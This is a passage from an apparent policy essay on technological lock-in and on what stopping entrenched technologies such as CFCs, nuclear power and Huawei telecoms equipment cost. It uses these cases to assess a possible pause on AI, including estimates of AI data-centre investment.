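Laboratory evidence also contradicts the theory. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between competing products in an artificial market, and the participants never got stuck with the worse one. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their 2009 conclusion that the danger of getting stuck "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But the participants could switch products in seconds and had not spent years learning to use one, as typists do with a keyboard.

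### When is lock-in a mistake?

Much of the dispute was about what lock-in means. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path dependence into three degrees.

In first-degree path dependence, the past determines the present but nobody is worse off for it. One of their examples is a factory owner who chooses a power system knowing that it will constrain the plant for decades. Another is a firm that keeps using old equipment because running it costs less than buying and running something new. In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can with what they know, but regret it when they later learn that another choice would have been better. In third-degree path dependence, people know of a better, feasible option and still don't take it.

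Only the third degree is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happens much. If somebody knows that B in Arthur's second table is the better technology, they can make money from it. For example, the owner of B could sell at a loss to the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. This kind of error lasts only if somebody knows enough to choose correctly and everybody who knows misses the chance to profit.

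The insurer in the earlier example, which was right to continue after learning that the risk was 7% a year, shows second-degree path dependence. If it had continued only because policyholders bore half the harm from any disaster, the lock-in would be third-degree, because an arrangement that made the insurer pay for all the harm would have led to a better choice.

So the claim about pausing does not require any third-degree cases. But people who can foresee that evidence of harm will come late can also take precautions, such as paying a few clerks to keep practising the old method. If a precaution is cheap and nobody takes it, the lock-in starts to look avoidable after all.

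Puffert's best candidate for an avoidable error is the British coal wagon. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking these "silly little bobtailed carriages", which were too small for modern freight. Later research that Puffert cites found that modern wagons and matching track facilities would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. They stayed in use until the government nationalised coal and the railways after the Second World War. A legal arrangement that had once made sense delayed the change more than the durability of the equipment did, and the change came quickly once Parliament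 altered that arrangement.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how lock-in can outlive the equipment. Puffert points out that durable equipment by itself locks its owner in only until it wears out. But railways hardly ever replace all their track and trains at once, so whatever they replace has to fit what remains. This is why the most common gauge in the world comes from the horse-drawn coal carts of a few mines near Newcastle, although nothing from those lines is still in service. When something needs replacing, then, a firm can leave a technology cheaply only if the new part doesn't have to work with the old ones.

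### Reactors that began in the Navy

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core. According to Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, engineers considered this design inferior to some others, but it still took over the market, largely because the US Navy adopted it early and paid to develop it. The Navy wanted reactors to drive ships and submarines, which have very different requirements from power stations.

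The design then moved to power plants on land. Puffert explains that during the Cold War, the American government cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear energy quickly than about finding the most efficient reactor. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a design intended for the aircraft carrier Enterprise, and the resulting plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after work began on the site. Each further order gave the manufacturers more experience. In the late 1960s, a utility could buy a light-water reactor that engineers understood well or risk one that few people had ever built. This closely matches Arthur's second table, with the Navy as the first adopter.

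The weak point in Cowan's argument is the claim that another design would have been better. It requires comparing light-water reactors, after decades of development, with what the alternatives might have become after the same amount of work, which nobody can observe. A few countries put serious money into alternatives, with mixed results. Britain built gas-cooled reactors, but one of them, Dungeness B, began construction in the mid-1960s and produced no electricity until 1983. France gave up its own gas-cooled line in 1969 and bought the American design. Canada did better with reactors cooled by heavy water, which it still runs and has exported. The Navy's head start probably explains why light water spread so quickly and widely, but it is much less certain that a different reactor would have been a better choice.

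In a later model by Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology improves it and also shows people how good it is. An early favourite therefore attracts more trials, and nobody finds out whether the neglected option was better. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would in principle be an avoidable error, because a central planner could pay for trials of the neglected option. With reactors, however, the early buyer that tipped the market was a government.

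### Fossil fuels

Fossil fuels are a stronger case than keyboards or reactors because governments have known for decades that they cause serious harm, and the world still burns them. Most governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, and in 2023 coal, oil and gas still supplied about four-fifths of the world's primary energy.

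Gregory Unruh called this carbon lock-in in his 2000 article *Understanding carbon lock-in*. He argued that the machines can't be understood separately from the institutions around them, and called the combination a techno-institutional complex. Cars need roads, filling stations, refineries and mechanics, and they also come with driving schools, insurers, engineering standards and government departments that build highways. In the United States, fuel taxes pay for many of the roads, and the roads encourage people to drive and buy more fuel. Replacing the engine would be hard enough by itself, and it is harder because each of the surrounding parts is set up to work with the others as they are.

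Arthur's model has only one kind of feedback, which is that a technology improves as more people adopt it. Unruh's account adds the need to fit existing infrastructure, as with railway gauge. A household whose gas boiler breaks down will usually buy another one while there is still a gas pipe in the street. Unruh also includes the effect of money already spent. A wind farm that would be much cheaper than building and running a new coal plant may still cost more than running an existing one.

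Climate researchers can put a figure on part of this lock-in by calculating committed emissions, which are the emissions that existing equipment will produce if its owners use it normally until it wears out. For a single power station the calculation is

committed emissions = yearly output × emissions per unit of output × remaining years of life.

A coal plant of 1,000 megawatts that runs at half its capacity produces about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 4 million tonnes a year. If the plant is ten years old and lasts for forty, it has thirty years left, so its committed emissions are 120 million tonnes. If its owner closes it when it is twenty-five, those emissions fall to 60 million tonnes. Researchers repeat this calculation for every power station they can find, and make similar estimates for factories, vehicles and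 buildings.

Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in a 2019 paper, *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, that existing energy equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than half of it from power stations. Power plants then planned or under construction would add another 188 billion. The world could emit only about 420 to 580 billion tonnes more and still have a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. Existing equipment alone was therefore enough to miss the target, unless its owners retired some of it early, used it less or captured the carbon. In its 2022 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave nearly the same central estimate of 660 billion tonnes, with a range of 460 to 890 billion.

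The results are very sensitive to how long equipment lasts. Tong and colleagues' estimates ranged from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on the lifetimes they assumed and how heavily owners used their equipment. In a simplified case where machines last forty years and their ages are evenly spread, the average machine has twenty years left, so the world is committed to about twenty years of emissions at the current rate. (The 658 billion tonnes were about eighteen years' worth at the 2018 rate.) If machines lasted only six years, the commitment would be about three years. The lifetime of equipment therefore determines how quickly a society that stops buying replacements can give up a technology without scrapping anything that still works.

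In 2010, Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated committed emissions at 496 billion tonnes. The estimate nine years later was about a third higher, although the methods differ somewhat and the world had by then already emitted much of the original amount. Owners must have been adding new equipment faster than the old equipment wore out.

Past investment is unlikely to be the only reason societies keep using fossil fuels. China built most of its coal plants after 2000, when the danger was well known, and money spent on older plants cannot explain why it built more. Coal was cheap, China needed a great deal of electricity, and most of the harm would fall on other countries and later generations. A country with no fossil-fuel equipment would have faced much the same temptation. Committed emissions are also only a forecast of what existing equipment will emit if it is used normally,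 and nothing physically prevents owners from closing plants early. The forecast shows how much would have to change but doesn't measure the cost of changing it.

### One design or a whole class of technology

A society can be locked into one design and still be able to give up the whole class of technology. Germany's last reactors were light-water reactors, and the country closed them when it gave up nuclear power, without needing a better design. Similarly, Sony's Betamax format never displaced its rival VHS, but almost everybody later abandoned videotape for discs and then streaming. Conversely, drivers switch easily from one make of car to another, but many of them could not get to work without a car.

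The obstacles to switching designs also differ from the obstacles to giving up a technology. People stay with a design mainly because nobody wants to move first, and the loss from switching may be small if everybody switches together. Arthur's example was the side of the road people drive on. A driver who changes sides alone will crash, but in September 1967, after years of preparation, the Swedish government moved the whole country from left to right in one night. Coordination helps much less when people have to give up a whole class of technology. It can even hurt, because an insurer that gives up AI alone can still send difficult claims to a firm that has kept it.

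The size of the loss also depends on what people can use instead. Someone who switches from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout can still type, and the two layouts differ by a few per cent, but someone who gives up typing altogether has to write by hand. Arthur's model cannot represent this larger loss because every firm in it has to choose one of two technologies.

For AI, the keyboard and reactor cases are therefore evidence only about whether users could switch from one developer's model to another's. Switching might be hard if their software and habits fit only the first model. Withdrawing all advanced models would be more like giving up fossil fuels, though most climate policy aims to keep the electricity and transport and change only the energy source. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, twelve years after coal had supplied about 40% of its electricity, and it kept its power supply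 because gas, wind and other sources had replaced coal. A pause on AI would be that easy only for tasks that people or ordinary software could take over.

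## How were technologies stopped after others had come to depend on them?

Governments have sometimes forced a technology out of use after other industries had built around it. The best-documented cases include the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators, nuclear power stations in several countries, and telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Owners had invested heavily in all three, but the cost of stopping depended much more on what could replace the technology and how quickly.

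### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds that manufacturers began using in the 1930s because they don't burn and are barely toxic. They cooled refrigerators and cars, filled plastic foam with bubbles, cleaned circuit boards and propelled deodorant out of spray cans. They are also stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it increases skin cancer and damages crops.

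In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within a few years, since other propellants were cheap. Other uses of CFCs continued. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs.

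Industry representatives estimated that American equipment relying on CFCs was worth about $135 billion. The figure is hard to check, and the industry had reasons to want it high, but the machines were numerous. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that Americans were using 100,000 chillers, the large machines that cool offices and hospitals, and 100 million car air conditioners.

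The treaty limited how much CFC a country could produce and import, in stages, but did not require anyone to switch these machines off. The first version froze consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Governments tightened the schedule as the scientific findings became more worrying and substitutes appeared. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) listed a complete phase-out among the options less than two years after the signing. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to stop by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

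The limits applied to new supply, so the owner of an old car could keep its air conditioner until it wore out, topping it up with CFC that mechanics had recovered from other machines. Owners could therefore use most of the equipment for its normal lifespan, which is the main reason the phase-out cost so much less than the equipment was worth.

Some CFC substitutes worked in existing machines. Chemical companies sold blends that a technician could put into a shop's freezer after changing little more than the oil, and many chillers could run on a related compound once they had new seals. Cars needed a bigger conversion, so carmakers switched their new models to another refrigerant in the early 1990s and left most older cars unconverted. In electronics, some firms found that they could stop washing circuit boards. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* reports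 that many users kept the same quality while using fewer chemicals and spending less.

If no substitute was ready, a country could ask the other parties to the Montreal Protocol for an essential-use exemption. They granted one only if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main case. CFCs propelled the drug, and manufacturers that changed the propellant had to reformulate the product and test it again. American pharmacies went on selling CFC inhalers of albuterol, the most common asthma drug, until the end of 2008, thirteen years after the general ban. The replacements were under patent, and Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that insured patients' average payment rose from about $14 to $25 a prescription.

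Users in rich countries mostly paid for the switch away from CFCs themselves, by buying more expensive chemicals and new equipment. In 1990, richer governments set up the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of the new technology in poorer countries. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and one grant of $150 million paid China to close its CFC factories. CFC producers did well because several of them also made the replacements and could charge more for them. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for these producers.

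Forecasts of the cost of phasing out CFCs tended to be too high. In 1988 the EPA expected a 50% cut to cost about $3.55 per kilogram of CFC avoided. By 1993 the goal had become complete elimination by 1996, and the agency's estimate had fallen to about $2.45. Critics expected much higher costs. Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, published in 1994 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, forecast that Americans would pay between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over ten years. Car air conditioners made up $28 billion to $42 billion of this. Energy accounted for more than half of the gap between the low and high totals, with estimates ranging from no extra cost to $32 billion, because nobody knew whether the new machines would use more electricity. By 2001, new American refrigerators used roughly half as much electricity as new ones had in 1987, helped by better compressors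 and federal efficiency standards.

The EPA's two figures are both forecasts and averages. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, used a better measure, the market price of CFCs once the limits applied. If the price rises to $10 a kilogram, everyone who can switch for less does so, which means switching would cost the remaining users at least $10 per kilogram. The refrigerant for older cars rose from about a dollar a pound in the late 1980s to more than ten dollars by the mid-1990s, partly because of tax, and smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes. The average cost could therefore be low even though people whose machines were hard to convert faced a high cost.

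The widest tally of the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits covers the whole world from 1987 to 2060. James Armstrong prepared it for the Canadian government, and IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) includes it in an appendix. The tally puts the costs at about $235 billion and the benefits at about $459 billion, not counting the monetary value of the skin cancers and cataracts avoided. Some costs were only postponed, however, because many of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well, so some owners have had to convert their equipment twice.

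### Nuclear power in Austria, Japan and Germany

Austria finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1978 but never ran it. In a referendum on 5 November that year, 50.47% of voters rejected the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes (Nonument, *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*). Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some of his opponents a reason besides safety to vote no. He stayed, and won the next election. After the referendum, Parliament banned nuclear power stations. Meadows (1987) described the plant as complete and loaded with fuel, while Austrians argued about turning it into a museum.

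Meadows puts the cost of Zwentendorf at 8 billion schillings, while Nonument puts it at more than 14 billion (about €1 billion), which may include years of upkeep. That money was a sunk cost, although either figure is often treated as the price of the referendum. Voters gave up the electricity that the finished plant could have produced cheaply. Running at 70% of its 692-megawatt capacity, it would have generated about 4.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity from other sources cost 0.3 schillings more per kilowatt-hour than running the plant, leaving it unused would have cost around 1.3 billion schillings a year.

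The plant was unusually easy for those voters to give up in one respect, because nobody had ever used its electricity and most of Austria's power came from rivers. The utilities later built a coal-fired station nearby and connected it to the power lines they had laid for Zwentendorf. The vote is therefore a case in which the owners had spent a great deal but nobody else depended on the plant, and the spending didn't prevent closure.

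Japan was getting more than a quarter of its electricity from 54 nuclear reactors when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every thirteen months, and after the accident local authorities would not agree to restarts. The reactors therefore shut down one after another, rather than all at once by government order, and the last one stopped in May 2012.

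Utilities filled the gap with gas, coal and oil plants, many of which had been partly idle. In the summer of 2011 the government also ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15%. The power stayed on, but the extra fuel cost Japan up to about ¥3.6 trillion (some $35 billion) a year. Two reactors ran again for just over a year from July 2012. Lasting restarts began in August 2015, under stricter safety rules, and by the end of 2025 utilities had restarted 14 reactors and retired about 20. Onagawa 2, which stopped on the day of the earthquake, stayed idle for more than thirteen years.

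In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many deaths Japan's nuclear shutdown had caused. Electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions, by up to 38% where utilities had relied most on nuclear power. The researchers used these differences to estimate how much the increases reduced electricity use. They then compared deaths on very cold days before and after the increases, because people who heat their homes less are more likely to die in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities that hold 28% of the population. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima, and concluded that stopping the reactors had probably killed more people than the accident.

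That comparison is weak. It used an early count of evacuation deaths, and the official total of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300, though the tsunami and the loss of homes contributed to some of them. The abstract of the final version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), kept the finding about cold weather but dropped the comparison. The effect of prices is also hard to separate from that of the government's campaign to save electricity in the same years. The number of deaths also depended on who paid for the extra fuel. If the government had covered the cost from taxes, household bills would have risen less and fewer people would have turned down the heating. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the air pollution from burning more coal, gas and oil.

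Nuclear reactors supplied 22% of Germany's electricity in 2010. The government had agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but weakened that agreement in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set closing dates for the rest, the last at the end of 2022. The final three ran until April 2023 because Russia had cut off most of its gas deliveries. The utilities sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

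The payment to the utilities was small compared with what other people lost. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They trained a statistical model on hourly data to predict how much each German power station runs under given conditions, such as demand and fuel prices. They then compared its predictions with the reactors closed and with them still operating, and found that largely coal and gas plants, along with imports, had replaced the lost nuclear power. They put a value on the extra fuel and pollution. Most of the cost came from people dying earlier because of dirtier air.

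Their 2019 working paper had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, so the result depends a good deal on assumptions, such as the value placed on an early death. The result also assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power either way. If the exit made politicians more willing to subsidise renewables, the true cost was lower. The usual reply is that the same wind turbines could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. Another objection is that the European Union caps carbon dioxide emissions from the power sector across its members, so extra emissions from a German coal plant may be offset by lower emissions elsewhere. But cuts elsewhere don't reduce the harm that the plant's soot and nitrogen oxides do to people nearby.

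Suppose a country has about ten reactors to close, and a severe accident would cost €500 billion, well above what the Japanese government expects to pay for Fukushima. Closing the reactors for €3 billion to €8 billion a year would then be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such an accident were above roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. By 2011, two accidents of this kind, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had occurred in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At that rate, ten reactors have a yearly risk of around 0.14%. Jarvis and colleagues similarly judge that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger considerably to think the exit worthwhile. The calculation leaves out uncertainty about the risk and how people feel about living near a reactor. The threshold would also have been much lower for a country with better substitutes than coal.

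### Removing Huawei equipment

Huawei makes antennas, switches and software for phone and broadband networks. In the 2010s it was often cheaper than its main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. American and British officials feared that the Chinese government could order the company to spy through this equipment or disable it. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) complains that American politicians never proved the accusation. The governments acted on a risk for which most of the evidence was secret or circumstantial.

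In March 2020 a US law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse small carriers for removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Carriers told the FCC this would cost $1.837 billion in total, according to Nextgov's *FCC Estimates Replacing Chinese Telecom Equipment Will Cost at Least $1.6 Billion* (2020). The FCC warned that the figure could grow because it came from companies that had come forward voluntarily. By February 2022 carriers had asked for $5.6 billion, and the FCC eventually approved $4.98 billion, 2.7 times the first estimate. Some of the increase came about because Congress had since allowed larger carriers to apply.

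Congress had set aside only $1.9 billion, which was $3.08 billion too little. The FCC could promise carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs, and many small rural companies could not raise the rest. Congress did not cover the shortfall until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the full amount. The FCC sent out the first of this money on 8 May 2025, which gave most carriers a year to finish.

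Most of them missed that deadline. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), dated 15 June, counts 53 completed projects out of 126. The figure had been 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026), so the work sped up a lot once carriers had both the money and a deadline. The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). In their latest updates to the FCC, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits, or had lost time to bad weather.

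American carriers were therefore still running some of this equipment more than six years after Congress called it a threat to national security. The FCC sold radio spectrum for $3.572 billion in June 2026 and used the proceeds to repay the loan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). This spared taxpayers part of the cost, though the government could have spent that money on something else.

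In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the sensitive core of 5G mobile networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. Four months later, the United States cut Huawei off from chips that relied on American technology. British security experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's equipment if its parts were redesigned as a result. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) quotes the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, promising "an irreversible path" to complete removal.

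Mobile operators paid for the UK's ban on Huawei equipment. GSMA Intelligence's *Huawei's ban in the UK* reports that the government expected the ban to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years. In City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*, a Vodafone executive says the company got no extra money and had "to scale back 5G". So the ban also affected phone customers, whose service improved more slowly, though this loss doesn't appear in any budget.

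Removing Huawei equipment from the core of UK networks took longer than the government had planned. BT's chief executive warned that going too fast could cut off service, and the government moved the deadline from January to December 2023, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*. BT met the 35% cap on time but missed the new core deadline, ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024) reports. Outsiders can't easily tell how close the operators are to meeting the 2027 deadline. When someone asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, whether the four big mobile operators had met each stage, it said it didn't hold the answer and referred them to a government department (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

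Britain was more lenient with broadband than with mobile networks. Huawei had 44% of the equipment in full-fibre networks in 2019, against 35% in the radio part of mobile networks, and fibre operators had fewer alternative suppliers. The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) therefore banned fibre operators from installing equipment affected by the American sanctions, but let them keep using what they already had. This fits the claim that greater dependence raises the threshold for stopping, though the danger may also have been smaller in that part of the network. The same document also gives growing dependence as a reason to act, warning that without intervention the country would very likely come to depend on Huawei, and that any attack or failure would then do more damage.

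Other countries are further behind. Canada announced in 2022 that carriers would have to remove Huawei equipment, the last of it by the end of 2027. Two of its largest operators, Bell and Telus, would not commit to the original deadline in December 2026 (Legree, 2026, *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment*). The European Commission proposed in January 2026 that mobile operators across the EU remove equipment from high-risk suppliers within three years of the law taking effect.

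Estimates of the cost of removing designated foreign vendors from Europe's telecoms networks differ widely, partly because of who made them. The European Commission expects mobile networks to spend €3 billion to €4 billion a year for three years, or €9 billion to €12 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), which seven operators paid for, estimates €16 billion to €22 billion for mobile networks, and €30 billion to €40 billion with fixed and transport networks included. A study done with the Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels estimates €57 billion for the telecoms sector.

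The operators' figure counts the full price of new equipment, some of which they would have had to buy anyway. If a radio unit lasts ten years and the operator replaces it four years early, the early removal costs roughly four-tenths of the unit's price, plus any extra labour. A seven-year timetable like Britain's therefore wastes much less equipment than a three-year one. But GSMA Intelligence expects the remaining suppliers to raise their prices by 24% for mobile equipment and 19% for fixed once a competitor has gone. Operators would keep paying those higher prices after they had removed all their Huawei equipment.

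### What made stopping cheap or expensive

| Case | What filled the gap | Time taken | Who bore most of the cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | New chemicals, some usable in old machines | About 8 years in rich countries, 22 in poorer ones | Users, with a fund for poorer countries | $235 billion worldwide to 2060 |
| Zwentendorf | Hydropower, later coal | Immediate | Public utilities and their customers | Cheap electricity never produced |
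| Japan | Imported gas, coal and oil, plus saving | 14 months, then partly reversed | Electricity customers | About ¥3.6 trillion a year at the peak |
| Germany | Coal, gas, imports and renewables | 12 years | People breathing dirtier air | €3 billion to €8 billion a year |
| Huawei, US | Other suppliers | More than 6 years, unfinished | Government | $4.98 billion approved |
| Huawei, UK | Other suppliers | 7 years planned | Operators and their customers | Up to £2 billion forecast |

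The amount owners had spent is a poor guide to these outcomes. The owners of Austria's Zwentendorf plant had just spent its whole construction budget and earned nothing, so they had more to lose relative to their investment than the owners of Germany's old reactors, which had been running for decades. Yet Austria gave up its plant with little harm to anyone else, while Germany's exit kept coal plants running harder for years. In both countries, the decision-makers could overrule the owners.

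Substitutes explain more about how these technologies were stopped. Electronics firms that could skip washing their circuit boards saved money by giving up CFCs, while asthma patients paid almost twice as much for inhalers. Japan could stop its reactors within fourteen months because its utilities already had spare gas and oil plants, though these were expensive to run. Substitutes also have to be available to everyone at the same time. A single carrier could easily have ordered antennas from Ericsson, but carriers across the United States were all competing for the same equipment and crews.

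Extra time helped when people used it to let equipment wear out. The CFC schedule gave factories time to develop replacements and let old machines keep running. American carriers also had several years to remove Huawei equipment, but for much of that time they lacked the money to start, so the delay helped them little. The danger also continues until the last machine is gone, so a long timetable prolongs it. CFCs already in refrigerators kept leaking, and any spying that Huawei's equipment made possible could have continued too.

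The cost forecasts were too high for CFCs and too low for American carriers. Rising CFC prices gave thousands of firms a reason to look for cheaper alternatives, and many found ones that the forecasters had not thought of. Rural carriers had little chance to do the same because they had to buy the same kind of equipment from one of a few suppliers. They also expected the government to pay, which gave them less reason to keep their estimates low.

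In all these cases people kept the service, as Britain kept its electricity when it gave up coal. Even the nuclear exits, which removed a whole class of technology, left people with electricity they could use as before, so they are only a partial guide to a general withdrawal of AI.

### Exits that failed

Famous exits are a biased sample. People write about the CFC phase-out because it worked, and governments are more likely to attempt an exit when they expect it to be cheap. The costs in these cases therefore probably understate the cost of abandoning a typical technology of the same size. A single exit despite large sunk costs is enough to refute the claim that such costs make stopping impossible, but these cases can't show how often societies that want to stop manage to do so.

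In March 1980, sixteen months after Austrians voted to give up the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, on which nobody yet relied, Swedes voted to run up to twelve reactors and then phase them all out. Parliament set 2010 as the final date. The reactors came to supply about 40% or more of Sweden's electricity. By 2010 only two of the twelve had closed, and parliament voted that year to allow new reactors to replace the others. Dependence was probably not the only reason Sweden kept its reactors. Worry about climate change had also made nuclear power more attractive, and Germany did close its reactors despite having got over a fifth of its electricity from them.

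The US EPA banned most products containing asbestos in 1989, on strong evidence that the fibres cause cancer. Two years later, a court struck down most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that less drastic measures would fail or that the benefits justified the costs. The United States did not ban the last type in commercial use until 2024, and mines elsewhere still produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

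Comparisons of predicted and actual costs have a similar problem. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules, a small fraction of those the agency has issued. Researchers can study costs only where usable records exist, and they may prefer rules with surprising results. We therefore can't safely conclude from the CFC case that stopping AI would also cost less than people expect.

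One way to reduce the bias is to start from a list drawn up before the outcome was known. The Montreal Protocol provides one, because it came to cover several groups of chemicals besides CFCs. Most disappeared roughly on schedule, but methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries, took longer. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, apart from critical uses, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for about 37% of what it had used in 1991, and it kept some exemptions for soil until 2016. Gareau contrasts this delay with the success on CFCs, which he attributes to the economic opportunities that the phase-out offered. Methyl bromide and CFCs both damaged ozone and fell under the same treaty, but strawberry growers had no single replacement for methyl bromide that killed as many kinds of pest.

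## How much has been invested around AI, and how fast does it wear out?

Five American technology companies are on course to spend about $1.2 trillion on buildings and equipment across 2025 and 2026, much of it for AI. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and owners expect to replace it within roughly six years. The rest goes on buildings and power supplies that last for decades. Businesses that use AI have also spent money on software, training and reorganisation. That spending is much harder to measure, but it may matter more for a pause because it changes how people work.

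### The cost of the data centres

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates what the American data centres will cost. He starts with one campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, most of it for around 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

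He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of the American projects in the pipeline by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. At his estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. His full estimate for 2025 to 2032 is higher, at $10.3 trillion, partly because companies will have to pay for some of the later projects before 2032. He also assumes that the cost per gigawatt rises by 4% a year, according to an interview reported by the Chinese journalist 许 in *史上最大投资潮*. The $10.3 trillion averages 3.6% of American GDP a year, compared with about 2.2% for railway building between 1870 and 1890, by his figures.

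The total depends heavily on how many of these projects companies finish. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed 200 gigawatts and estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP. His estimate rose by a quarter over the next six months. He also warned that shortages of power or chips could prevent companies from building tens of gigawatts. Goldman Sachs's baseline forecast is $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031. The historical comparisons are uncertain too. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for electrification fell from 1.1% of GDP in the March draft to about 0.5% in the interview.

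### Money spent, promised and forecast

Most of the $10.3 trillion is a forecast. The five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent a little over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. The two years together make up about an eighth of his total. The comparison is rough, since other companies are also building, and some of the five companies' money went abroad or on things other than AI. For example, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which its cloud-computing division accounted for $51.1 billion.

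Companies have also promised large sums that they haven't yet paid. In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve counted these promises at seven large technology firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. It found more than $1 trillion in signed leases that had not started, and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, puts the unstarted leases of five firms at about $1.3 trillion. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

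Adding these promises to the forecast would count some spending twice, because the forecast already includes chips that Alphabet has agreed to buy next year. The Fed's figures are also maximums, and the firms will never have to pay some of the guarantees.

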